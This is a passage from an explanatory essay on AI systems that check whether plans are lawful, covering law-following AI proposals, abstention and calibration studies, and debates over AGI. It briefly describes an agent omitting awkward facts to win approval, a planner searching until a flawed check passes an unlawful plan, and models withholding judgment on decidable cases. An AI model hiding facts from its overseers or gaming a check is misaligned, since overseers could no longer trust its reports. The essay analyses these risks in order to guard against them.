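In his posts, O'Keefe proposed weighing legal risks heavily against an action's benefits rather than simply minimising lawbreaking, which would make a system too cautious to be useful. The system would refuse to do what was clearly illegal and consult a legal adviser when it was unsure. The adviser, which could be a human lawyer or another program, would estimate how likely an idealised court would be to find the action unlawful and how serious the consequences would be. The system would not have to know all the law, but it would have to recognise a doubtful case.

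O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent would be much less efficient if it had to consult a human lawyer on every question, Lawfare reports. In the example above, the lawyer reviews 590 plans instead of 10,000.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) gives a rule for when a system should ask for a review. The system should decide alone if its probability of being wrong is no greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs €50 and an error costs €5,000, it should ask whenever it has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If an error costs only €500, it can decide alone with up to a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

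This rule adapts to the stakes, but someone has to put a number on how bad each error is. That is reasonable for a late tax return and much less so for a death. Designers could combine the two approaches by setting an absolute limit for the gravest offences and weighing the errors against each other for the rest.

An agent seeking approval for its plan also has a reason to leave out awkward facts, a problem O'Keefe recognised. The idealised court would know every fact, but a real adviser may know only what the agent discloses, so the adviser also needs independent evidence.

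### Deciding only the clear cases

Consulting an adviser helps only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) measures this by coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and risk, its error rate on those cases. For example, a check that is right 90 percent of the time overall might be right 99 percent of the time on the four fifths of plans where it is most confident, and only 54 percent of the time on the rest. If the system passes the rest to a lawyer, its error rate on the plans it decides falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, without any improvement in the check itself.

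To choose those cases well, the system needs probabilities that are calibrated and that also separate easy cases from hard ones.

Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested a system that used word frequencies to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. After tuning, the system decided 14 percent of the cases by itself, with 96.8 percent accuracy, and left the rest to people. This shows that even a simple narrow system can identify some cases that it will probably get right. However, the Court had found a violation in about 90 percent of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have been right nearly as often.

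The method was also supposed to keep the error rate below a chosen limit, with only a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. This worked for the common outcome, where the error rate exceeded the limit in 1.5 percent of repeated tests. For the rare outcome, "no violation", it exceeded the limit in 46 percent of them, because the system had too few examples. A legality check would face the same difficulty with unlawful plans, which are usually rarer than lawful ones.

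### Do legal AI systems know when they are wrong?

Language models often give a verdict without the facts they need. Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado and left out at least one essential fact from more than half of them. For those questions, the right answer was that the case was inconclusive. The models had the relevant law and official guidance. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after the researchers added detailed instructions, including one to withhold judgment when critical facts were missing:

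| | Complete cases, before | Incomplete cases, before | Complete cases, after | Incomplete cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |

The original prompt's request for a "clear determination" may have made the models less likely to withhold judgment. The new instructions helped with incomplete cases, but they also made GPT-5.2 withhold judgment on many cases it could have decided.

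A checklist worked better. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed every legal requirement, a second compared each requirement with the facts, and a third reviewed the result. The system gave a verdict only if nothing essential was missing, and it was right on 89 percent of both kinds of case. Real cases may be harder because their facts are often ambiguous or disputed rather than missing.

Models can also choose an authority when none of the available ones fits. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions and asked which of five summaries described the ruling the court was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the correct summary with one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose models still chose a summary in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. In a smaller trial that asked for confidence,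 GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 91 percent in its wrong choices. The models tested were mostly cheap ones given little or no time to reason, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly chose a summary for only 30 percent of the altered passages, but it also abstained on 26 percent of the passages that had a correct answer.

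Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited the wrong ruling in 18.4 percent of passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, the rate fell to 9.4 percent, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3 to 12.7 percent. Demir knows of no measurement of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If a wrong citation is ten times worse, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person.

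A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked three AI services to decide 60 Indian contract cases and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 4 cases, Perplexity in 9 and Meta AI in 19. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 70 percent on ten cases about a remedy that Parliament changed in 2018, but confidence stayed near 9. The researchers told the services to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which probably made them sound more certain.

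Some models have the opposite fault. The 2025 study *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* tested whether models could tell that one court decision had overruled another. Most models abstained too often, while GPT-5 abstained on only 3 of 236 questions.

### Searching for a plan that passes

A planner that keeps proposing plans until one passes will tend to find unlawful plans that the check mistakenly passes. The check from the start of this section passes 95 percent of lawful plans and 5 percent of unlawful ones. Suppose a customer demands a delivery so fast that only 10 of the planner's 1,000 candidate schedules are lawful. On average, the check passes 9.5 of the lawful schedules and 49.5 of the unlawful ones. If the planner picks at random from the schedules that pass, there is an 84 percent chance that its choice is unlawful.

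If no lawful schedule exists, the check should reject every schedule the planner proposes. Each unlawful proposal has a 5 percent chance of passing, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 45 passes is 90 percent. This can happen without any intent to cheat. A firm could therefore find that only 1 approval in 1,900 is wrong when it tests the check on ordinary plans, but get much worse results once it connects the check to a planner.

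Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this effect. If a share *p* of the candidates is good, and the check passes good ones with probability *t* and bad ones with probability *f*, the chance of ending up with a good one can never exceed:

```
p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)
```

For the urgent delivery this is 16 percent. More attempts make it more likely that something will pass, but cannot raise this ceiling. A second check would help if its errors were independent, but different checks often make the same mistakes. In one mathematics test that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of the eight language models judging them.

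The more attempts a model needs to pass a check, the more likely it is that the answer that passes is wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts re-examined solutions to mathematics problems that had passed an automatic check. They judged 28 percent of the solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35 percent when it had needed three or four, and 49 percent when it had needed five to eight. Problems that take more attempts are harder, so a larger share of the solutions that pass are wrong ones that passed by chance.

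A legality check should therefore report how many plans it rejected before one passed. The firm could also limit the number of attempts and use a separate final check that the planner cannot consult during its search. These precautions matter more if the planner chooses the most profitable plan that passes, because breaking a rule is often what makes a plan profitable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses a related bias in estimates of value, which comes from choosing the option with the best forecast.

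### How well do lawyers predict?

People are not perfectly calibrated either. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers with a case approaching trial what minimum outcome they would count as a win and how likely they were to achieve it. The lawyers put their chances at 64 percent on average, and they succeeded in 57 percent of the 481 cases whose results the researchers later learned.

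This average hides larger errors at both ends of the range. Among lawyers who put their chance of success at 45 percent or less, the average estimate was 27 percent and the success rate was 48 percent. Among civil lawyers whose estimates were above 75 percent, the average estimate was 81 percent and the success rate was 63 percent. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than the others. Asking lawyers to first list reasons they might fail did not improve their calibration.

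One reason experience doesn't help may be that lawyers misremember their goals. When the researchers asked afterwards, 66 percent said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57 percent had.

These results suggest that passing a doubtful case to a lawyer will not remove the doubt, and that the lawyer's confidence needs checking too. They do not show that lawyers are wrong about 40 percent of legal questions, because the study covered disputes that had not settled early, and the lawyers were predicting their own success, which also depended on witnesses, negotiations and their own ambitions. Nearly any transport lawyer, for example, would be right that a 100-hour fortnight is unlawful.

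It is fair to compare a machine with what would happen without it. If a lawyer would otherwise have reviewed the plan, that lawyer is the right comparison. But few haulage firms pay a lawyer to read every driver's schedule, and an imperfect check may be much better than none.

### Should a machine always obey?

Even a perfect legality check would not settle whether a machine should always act on its result. Participants in the workshop that Lawfare reported on compared automatic obedience to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law. Zurich, for instance, scrapped a traffic camera after it had generated millions in fines. Legislators may also have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them only in serious cases.

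The legal scholar Bart Custers argued in 2023 that perfect enforcement hinders the development of the law. People who break a law sometimes help society see that it is unjust. Rosa Parks's arrest in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, set off a boycott that helped end segregation on the city's buses. A machine that made such laws impossible to break would remove one way of changing them.

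One reply is that a machine's refusal to break the law differs from punishing a person who does, because the owner of a law-abiding AI agent can still commit the offence without its help. This reply becomes weaker as people depend more on machines. For example, a passenger cannot take over the driving in a driverless car that has no steering wheel.

Another reply is that the law already allows for some emergencies. The driving rules, for example, make an exception for reaching a suitable stopping place. An accurate check would take such exceptions into account. Some also argue that strict obedience would expose bad laws and create pressure to repeal them, whereas unenforced laws can remain on the books indefinitely. But repeal can take years, and the people whom a bad law harms may have little political influence.

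O'Keefe and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by not requiring agents to obey every law, though someone then has to choose which laws count. The workshop proceedings conclude that for many laws, obedience should probably not be perfect. This is a reason to tolerate some minor violations, but not to build a less accurate check. The people responsible can decide whether to go ahead with a plan that puts a driver three minutes over the limit only if the check reports the violation.

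## Does the task require general intelligence?

Suppose one of the haulage firm's hourly-paid drivers tells her manager in January that she is pregnant and will go on leave in April. The manager enters the dates in the staff calendar. The scheduling software has instructions to avoid last-minute changes, so from February it stops offering her shifts and gives her routes to a replacement. Every schedule respects the limits on driving and working time, but the plan is unlawful. Under EU law, putting a woman at a disadvantage because she is pregnant or about to take maternity leave is sex discrimination.

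The software's designers built its legality check for road transport law and did not think about pregnancy. Most arguments about whether checking a plan's legality requires general intelligence sound convincing when someone expected that kind of violation, so they are worth testing on this plan too.

### Facts, common sense and side effects

The case for general intelligence starts with the idea that almost any fact can become legally relevant. A truck's colour is irrelevant to legal limits on driving hours, but copying the colour of a competitor's trucks can infringe a trademark. Any list of relevant facts that designers write in advance will therefore leave some out. Here the crucial fact was in the calendar, but the software treated it as an ordinary gap in a driver's availability.

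Applying legal standards also takes common sense, because a duty to take reasonable care does not list the precautions it requires. A driver who leaves a truck unlocked and running beside a playground breaks no driving limits, but a court would expect the driver to know that curious children might climb in. McCarty chose corporate tax for TAXMAN partly because it requires so little commonsense knowledge.

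A plan can also have effects in any field. A new delivery schedule might keep the depot's neighbours awake, spoil a load of food or cost a pregnant woman her income. A checker would have to understand all of these effects, which seems close to performing most cognitive tasks.

These arguments show that checking unrestricted plans takes very broad knowledge, but general intelligence is a stronger requirement. To catch the discrimination, a system has to notice that one driver is losing her shifts, find out why, and know that the law forbids treating her worse for that reason, but it doesn't have to be able to design a bridge or write a novel. Human lawyers don't understand everything a plan involves either, and they ask engineers or doctors when they need to.

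The argument from common sense was stronger when programmers had to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. General-purpose models have since learned much of it from text, so the argument now applies mainly to rule engines and small classifiers.

General intelligence isn't enough either. People have it, but in the copyright experiment they still often chose protected photographs when nobody reminded them. The firm's manager could easily have approved the February schedule without thinking about discrimination.

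### Is law easier to understand than people are?

In the 2020 forum discussion about limiting an AI's probability of breaking the law, the machine-learning researcher Rohin Shah objected that nobody can write a program that defines what counts as breaking the law. He argued that developers could train a system to learn this, but then they might as well train one to learn what its user wants, which would be much more useful.

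To apply a rule against killing literally, a program would need to list every person and estimate the probability that an action will shorten someone's life, when its only input might be the pixels from a camera. Shah thought that any system that could do this could probably also follow the instruction to do what the user wants. Someone who hires a manager for a paperclip factory doesn't have to tell the manager not to kill anybody.

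O'Keefe replied that law is probably more definite than human values because it has authoritative texts and procedures for settling disputes. Many harmful actions are also illegal, and he guessed that a machine could often be more confident that an action is illegal than that it is harmful. He had low confidence in this view because he was not an expert in AI.

Shah agreed that "human values" were hard to pin down, but he was aiming only for a system that does what its user intends without deceiving or manipulating them. He pointed out that a single law could require that, and following all laws seemed much harder than following that one. O'Keefe thought the additional laws would add relatively little difficulty, because lawyers can apply the same methods of research and interpretation to almost any law.

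They also disagreed about which ability machines would acquire first. O'Keefe expected machines to learn law before human values because law is more formal. Shah expected that a machine would need to understand ordinary language before law, and that by then it would also understand everyday requests. Shah was right, since the models that can read a statute can also follow a casual request. But O'Keefe's point about authoritative texts matters for testing, because researchers can check a model's legal answers against statutes and judgments but have no comparable standard for what people want.

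An argument in Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) supports Shah's side. A system that follows only the letter of the law may find ways to satisfy the wording while defeating the law's purpose. To follow the spirit, the system has to infer the purpose behind each rule, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this task "collapses back into value alignment", the problem of getting a machine to act on human values. This goes too far for a legality check, because lawyers infer purposes from preambles, legislative debates and earlier rulings, and a system can predict their conclusions without sharing anyone's values.

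In the case of the pregnant driver, what the user wants differs from what the law requires. Software that understood the manager perfectly would know that he wants reliable deliveries at low cost, and he might be happy with the February schedule. The law is clear, but a system would miss the problem unless it checked discrimination law. Understanding the user therefore cannot replace a legality check. Shah claimed that the same abilities serve both tasks, and that still seems right. Those abilities include a good command of language and plenty of everyday knowledge, but his argument does not show that they amount to general intelligence.

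### Keeping the domain small

Designers can reduce the need for broad knowledge by limiting what a system does. A program that only chooses departure times for routes that people have already assigned has little opportunity to discriminate against anyone.

This works if the limits apply to the planner. Limiting only the checker is dangerous because the planner can still cause harm in areas that nobody examines. The firm's check covered transport law thoroughly, but it passed the February schedule because the harm lay in an area it didn't examine.

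Hiding sensitive information from the software may not help either. If the calendar showed only that the driver was available until the end of March, without the reason, the software might still give her shifts to drivers with longer availability. It would be safer to guarantee each driver a fixed share of the shifts and let the software choose only the times and routes. The firm would lose some efficiency, and the system's designers, rather than the software, would have to recognise that allocating shifts is a legal risk.

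### A patchwork of services

Another way to cover many domains is to combine many narrow systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI could consist of many services that each perform a limited range of tasks, rather than a single general agent. He pictured the services as tiles that cover parts of the space of all possible tasks, with gaps where nobody has built a service yet.

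A system could find the right service for a task by representing each task and each service as a long list of numbers, chosen so that similar tasks get similar numbers, and then picking the service whose list is closest to the task's. If no existing service is close enough, a slower and more expensive service could develop a new one.

A separate specialized system could handle each of the five steps of a legality check. A traffic model could forecast the driving hours, a search tool could find the relevant law, a classifier could decide whether its terms apply, a rule engine could apply the exceptions, and another model could estimate how a court would rule.

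But the February schedule looks like any other truck schedule, so matching by similarity would probably send it to the services for transport law. The firm might have an excellent service for discrimination law that never receives the plan. Sending every plan to every service would solve this problem but produce more false alarms. If 40 services each wrongly flag 2 percent of lawful plans, and their errors are independent, about 55 percent of lawful plans will raise at least one false alarm. Getting that down to 4 percent would require each service to wrongly flag only about 1 lawful plan in 1,000.

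In Drexler's model, a broad, integrated set of services that can keep extending itself "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". The model is therefore a good argument that no *single component* of a legality check has to be generally intelligent. But the system as a whole may still have to be if the check must cover every domain, including ones that nobody foresaw.

A simpler system would flag risks and leave people to resolve them. A rule that flags any driver whose hours fall by more than half would have caught the February schedule without encoding any discrimination law. It would also flag drivers who had asked for time off, but a manager could clear those flags quickly. Such alarms can catch violations that nobody foresaw, but only if the violations affect something the alarms measure. An alarm on hours would miss a truck being sent over a bridge too weak for it.

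The result of a narrow check can at least include its scope. If the result is "lawful *under the driving and working time rules*", the manager knows that nobody has checked the plan against other laws.

### Small legal models against large general ones

Several studies have compared specialised legal models with general-purpose ones. For *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), legal experts selected 1,623 cases from the Supreme Court of India. Models had to predict from the facts of each case which of seven offences applied, such as murder, rioting or cheating. The researchers trained InLegalBERT, a small model for Indian legal text, on about 1,100 of the cases. The general-purpose models received descriptions of the offences and at most a few examples.

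The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1, penalising both missed offences and wrongly predicted ones. InLegalBERT averaged 0.82, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-4, averaged 0.75. These published averages do not quite match the scores for the individual offences, which average 0.79 for InLegalBERT and 0.75 for a DeepSeek model given a few examples. The specialist model's lead may therefore be smaller than the published averages suggest.

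The study is evidence that a small model with plenty of training examples can beat older general-purpose models at choosing from a short, fixed list. It is much weaker evidence about legality checks. In every case, the Court had upheld at least one of the seven offences, so the study never tested whether the models could recognise lawful conduct. The models also couldn't have reported an offence that was not on the list, such as the violation in the February schedule.

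A model could predict the correct offence for the wrong reason. In one case, GPT-4 correctly predicted rioting but based the prediction on a passage about a scuffle, which is not enough to establish that offence. The experts had marked a different passage, which alleged that the accused led a group that assaulted and threatened hospital staff.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, made a broader comparison. They tested models on 3,462 real Chinese cases, with tasks such as identifying the disputed issues and predicting the penalty. They also used some American questions, including a set about what New York's rules of judicial ethics allow judges to do. These are some of the scores, where 1 is perfect:

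| | Chinese cases | Judicial ethics |
|---|---|---|
| WisdomInterrogatory (legal model) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B (legal model) | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before legal training | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B, before legal training | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The two existing legal models did badly, which Hu and colleagues attribute to their outdated general-purpose base models. The results for Llama and Qwen support this explanation, since the same legal training produced a much better specialist from the stronger of the two. The trained version of Qwen beat every general-purpose model on the Chinese cases, so the older legal models' poor results do not show that specialisation itself is harmful.

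That win is limited because the training examples came from Chinese judicial documents like those in the test, and several of the researchers had also created the test. The judicial ethics questions are closer to a legality check, because they come from a committee that advises judges on what they may do. Legal training improved both small models on these questions, but GPT-5.1 still scored much higher. Some of its lead may come from memorization, since the committee publishes its opinions online.

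The trained Qwen model is also not purely narrow. It began as a general-purpose model, and the worked reasoning in its training examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose systems by the variety of tasks they can perform. It even includes models that predict molecular structures, because developers can adapt them to different uses. By that standard, many specialized legal models are general-purpose systems with extra training.

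These results and the rule engine's lead over language models on hearsay suggest that specialisation helps when the task is well defined. None of the studies tested a specialised system on a violation in a field of law that its designers had left out.

### Do the models of 2026 have general intelligence?

If general-purpose models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), the question of what AI can do without it concerns only narrow systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release of GPT-6 Astra as the start of "the AGI era". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that agreement is even less likely because many definitions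 come from the companies that sell the models.

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets one of the most demanding standards, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Checking whether a plan is lawful cannot require general intelligence in this sense, because lawyers do it for a living and no lawyer outperforms other people at most jobs.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether an AI can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted components and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with long-term memory an especially serious weakness. The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than GPT-5, but these scores do not show how close the newer models are to 100 percent.

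A legality check does not require all ten components. One of them is hearing, and a deaf lawyer can judge whether a plan is legal as well as anyone. Poor long-term memory is a bigger handicap, since a check may depend on what the firm did months ago, but a database can make up for some of it. A system could therefore fall well short of general intelligence on this definition and still be good at foreseeing that a plan would be unlawful.

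Google DeepMind's definition has several levels and compares AI with people skilled at each task. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent" AGI has to match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind's 2025 update placed the models of that time one level lower, at "emerging" AGI. Skilled people are the right comparison for legal work, but a legality check has to match them only at law and forecasting, with broad but shallower knowledge of everything else. By this definition too, the check seems to require less than general intelligence.

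The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general ability to reason. He created the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Learning efficiently matters for violations that nobody foresaw, because the system may have had little practice with them.

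The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn in new situations, although ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. But an agent in a game can try an action and see what happens, whereas a legality check has to be right before anyone acts. Astra also scored lower on tests closer to ordinary work, with 59.3 percent on a set of complex professional tasks and 41.4 percent on a set of office automation tasks.

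*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that success on tests shows competence only at a particular mix of tasks. This is a useful warning to a firm that has tested its check only on transport plans. But the argument applies to any agent with finite resources, so, like the argument from undecidability, it gives no reason to think general intelligence would solve the problem.

On the loosest definition, machines have had general intelligence for years. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality separate from level of performance. On his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He regards language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks.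 Others disagree. Joscha Bach, for instance, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text. But a warning about the February schedule would be just as useful however much text the system had needed to learn the law.

If Agüera y Arcas is right, a machine that can read any statute in its original wording already has general intelligence. The systems without it are then mostly rule engines and small classifiers, which can foresee a violation only if their designers provided for that kind. Checking unrestricted plans would require general intelligence in this sense, but having it would not guarantee much legal skill, since GPT-3.5 had it and earned no better than a B in law-school exams.
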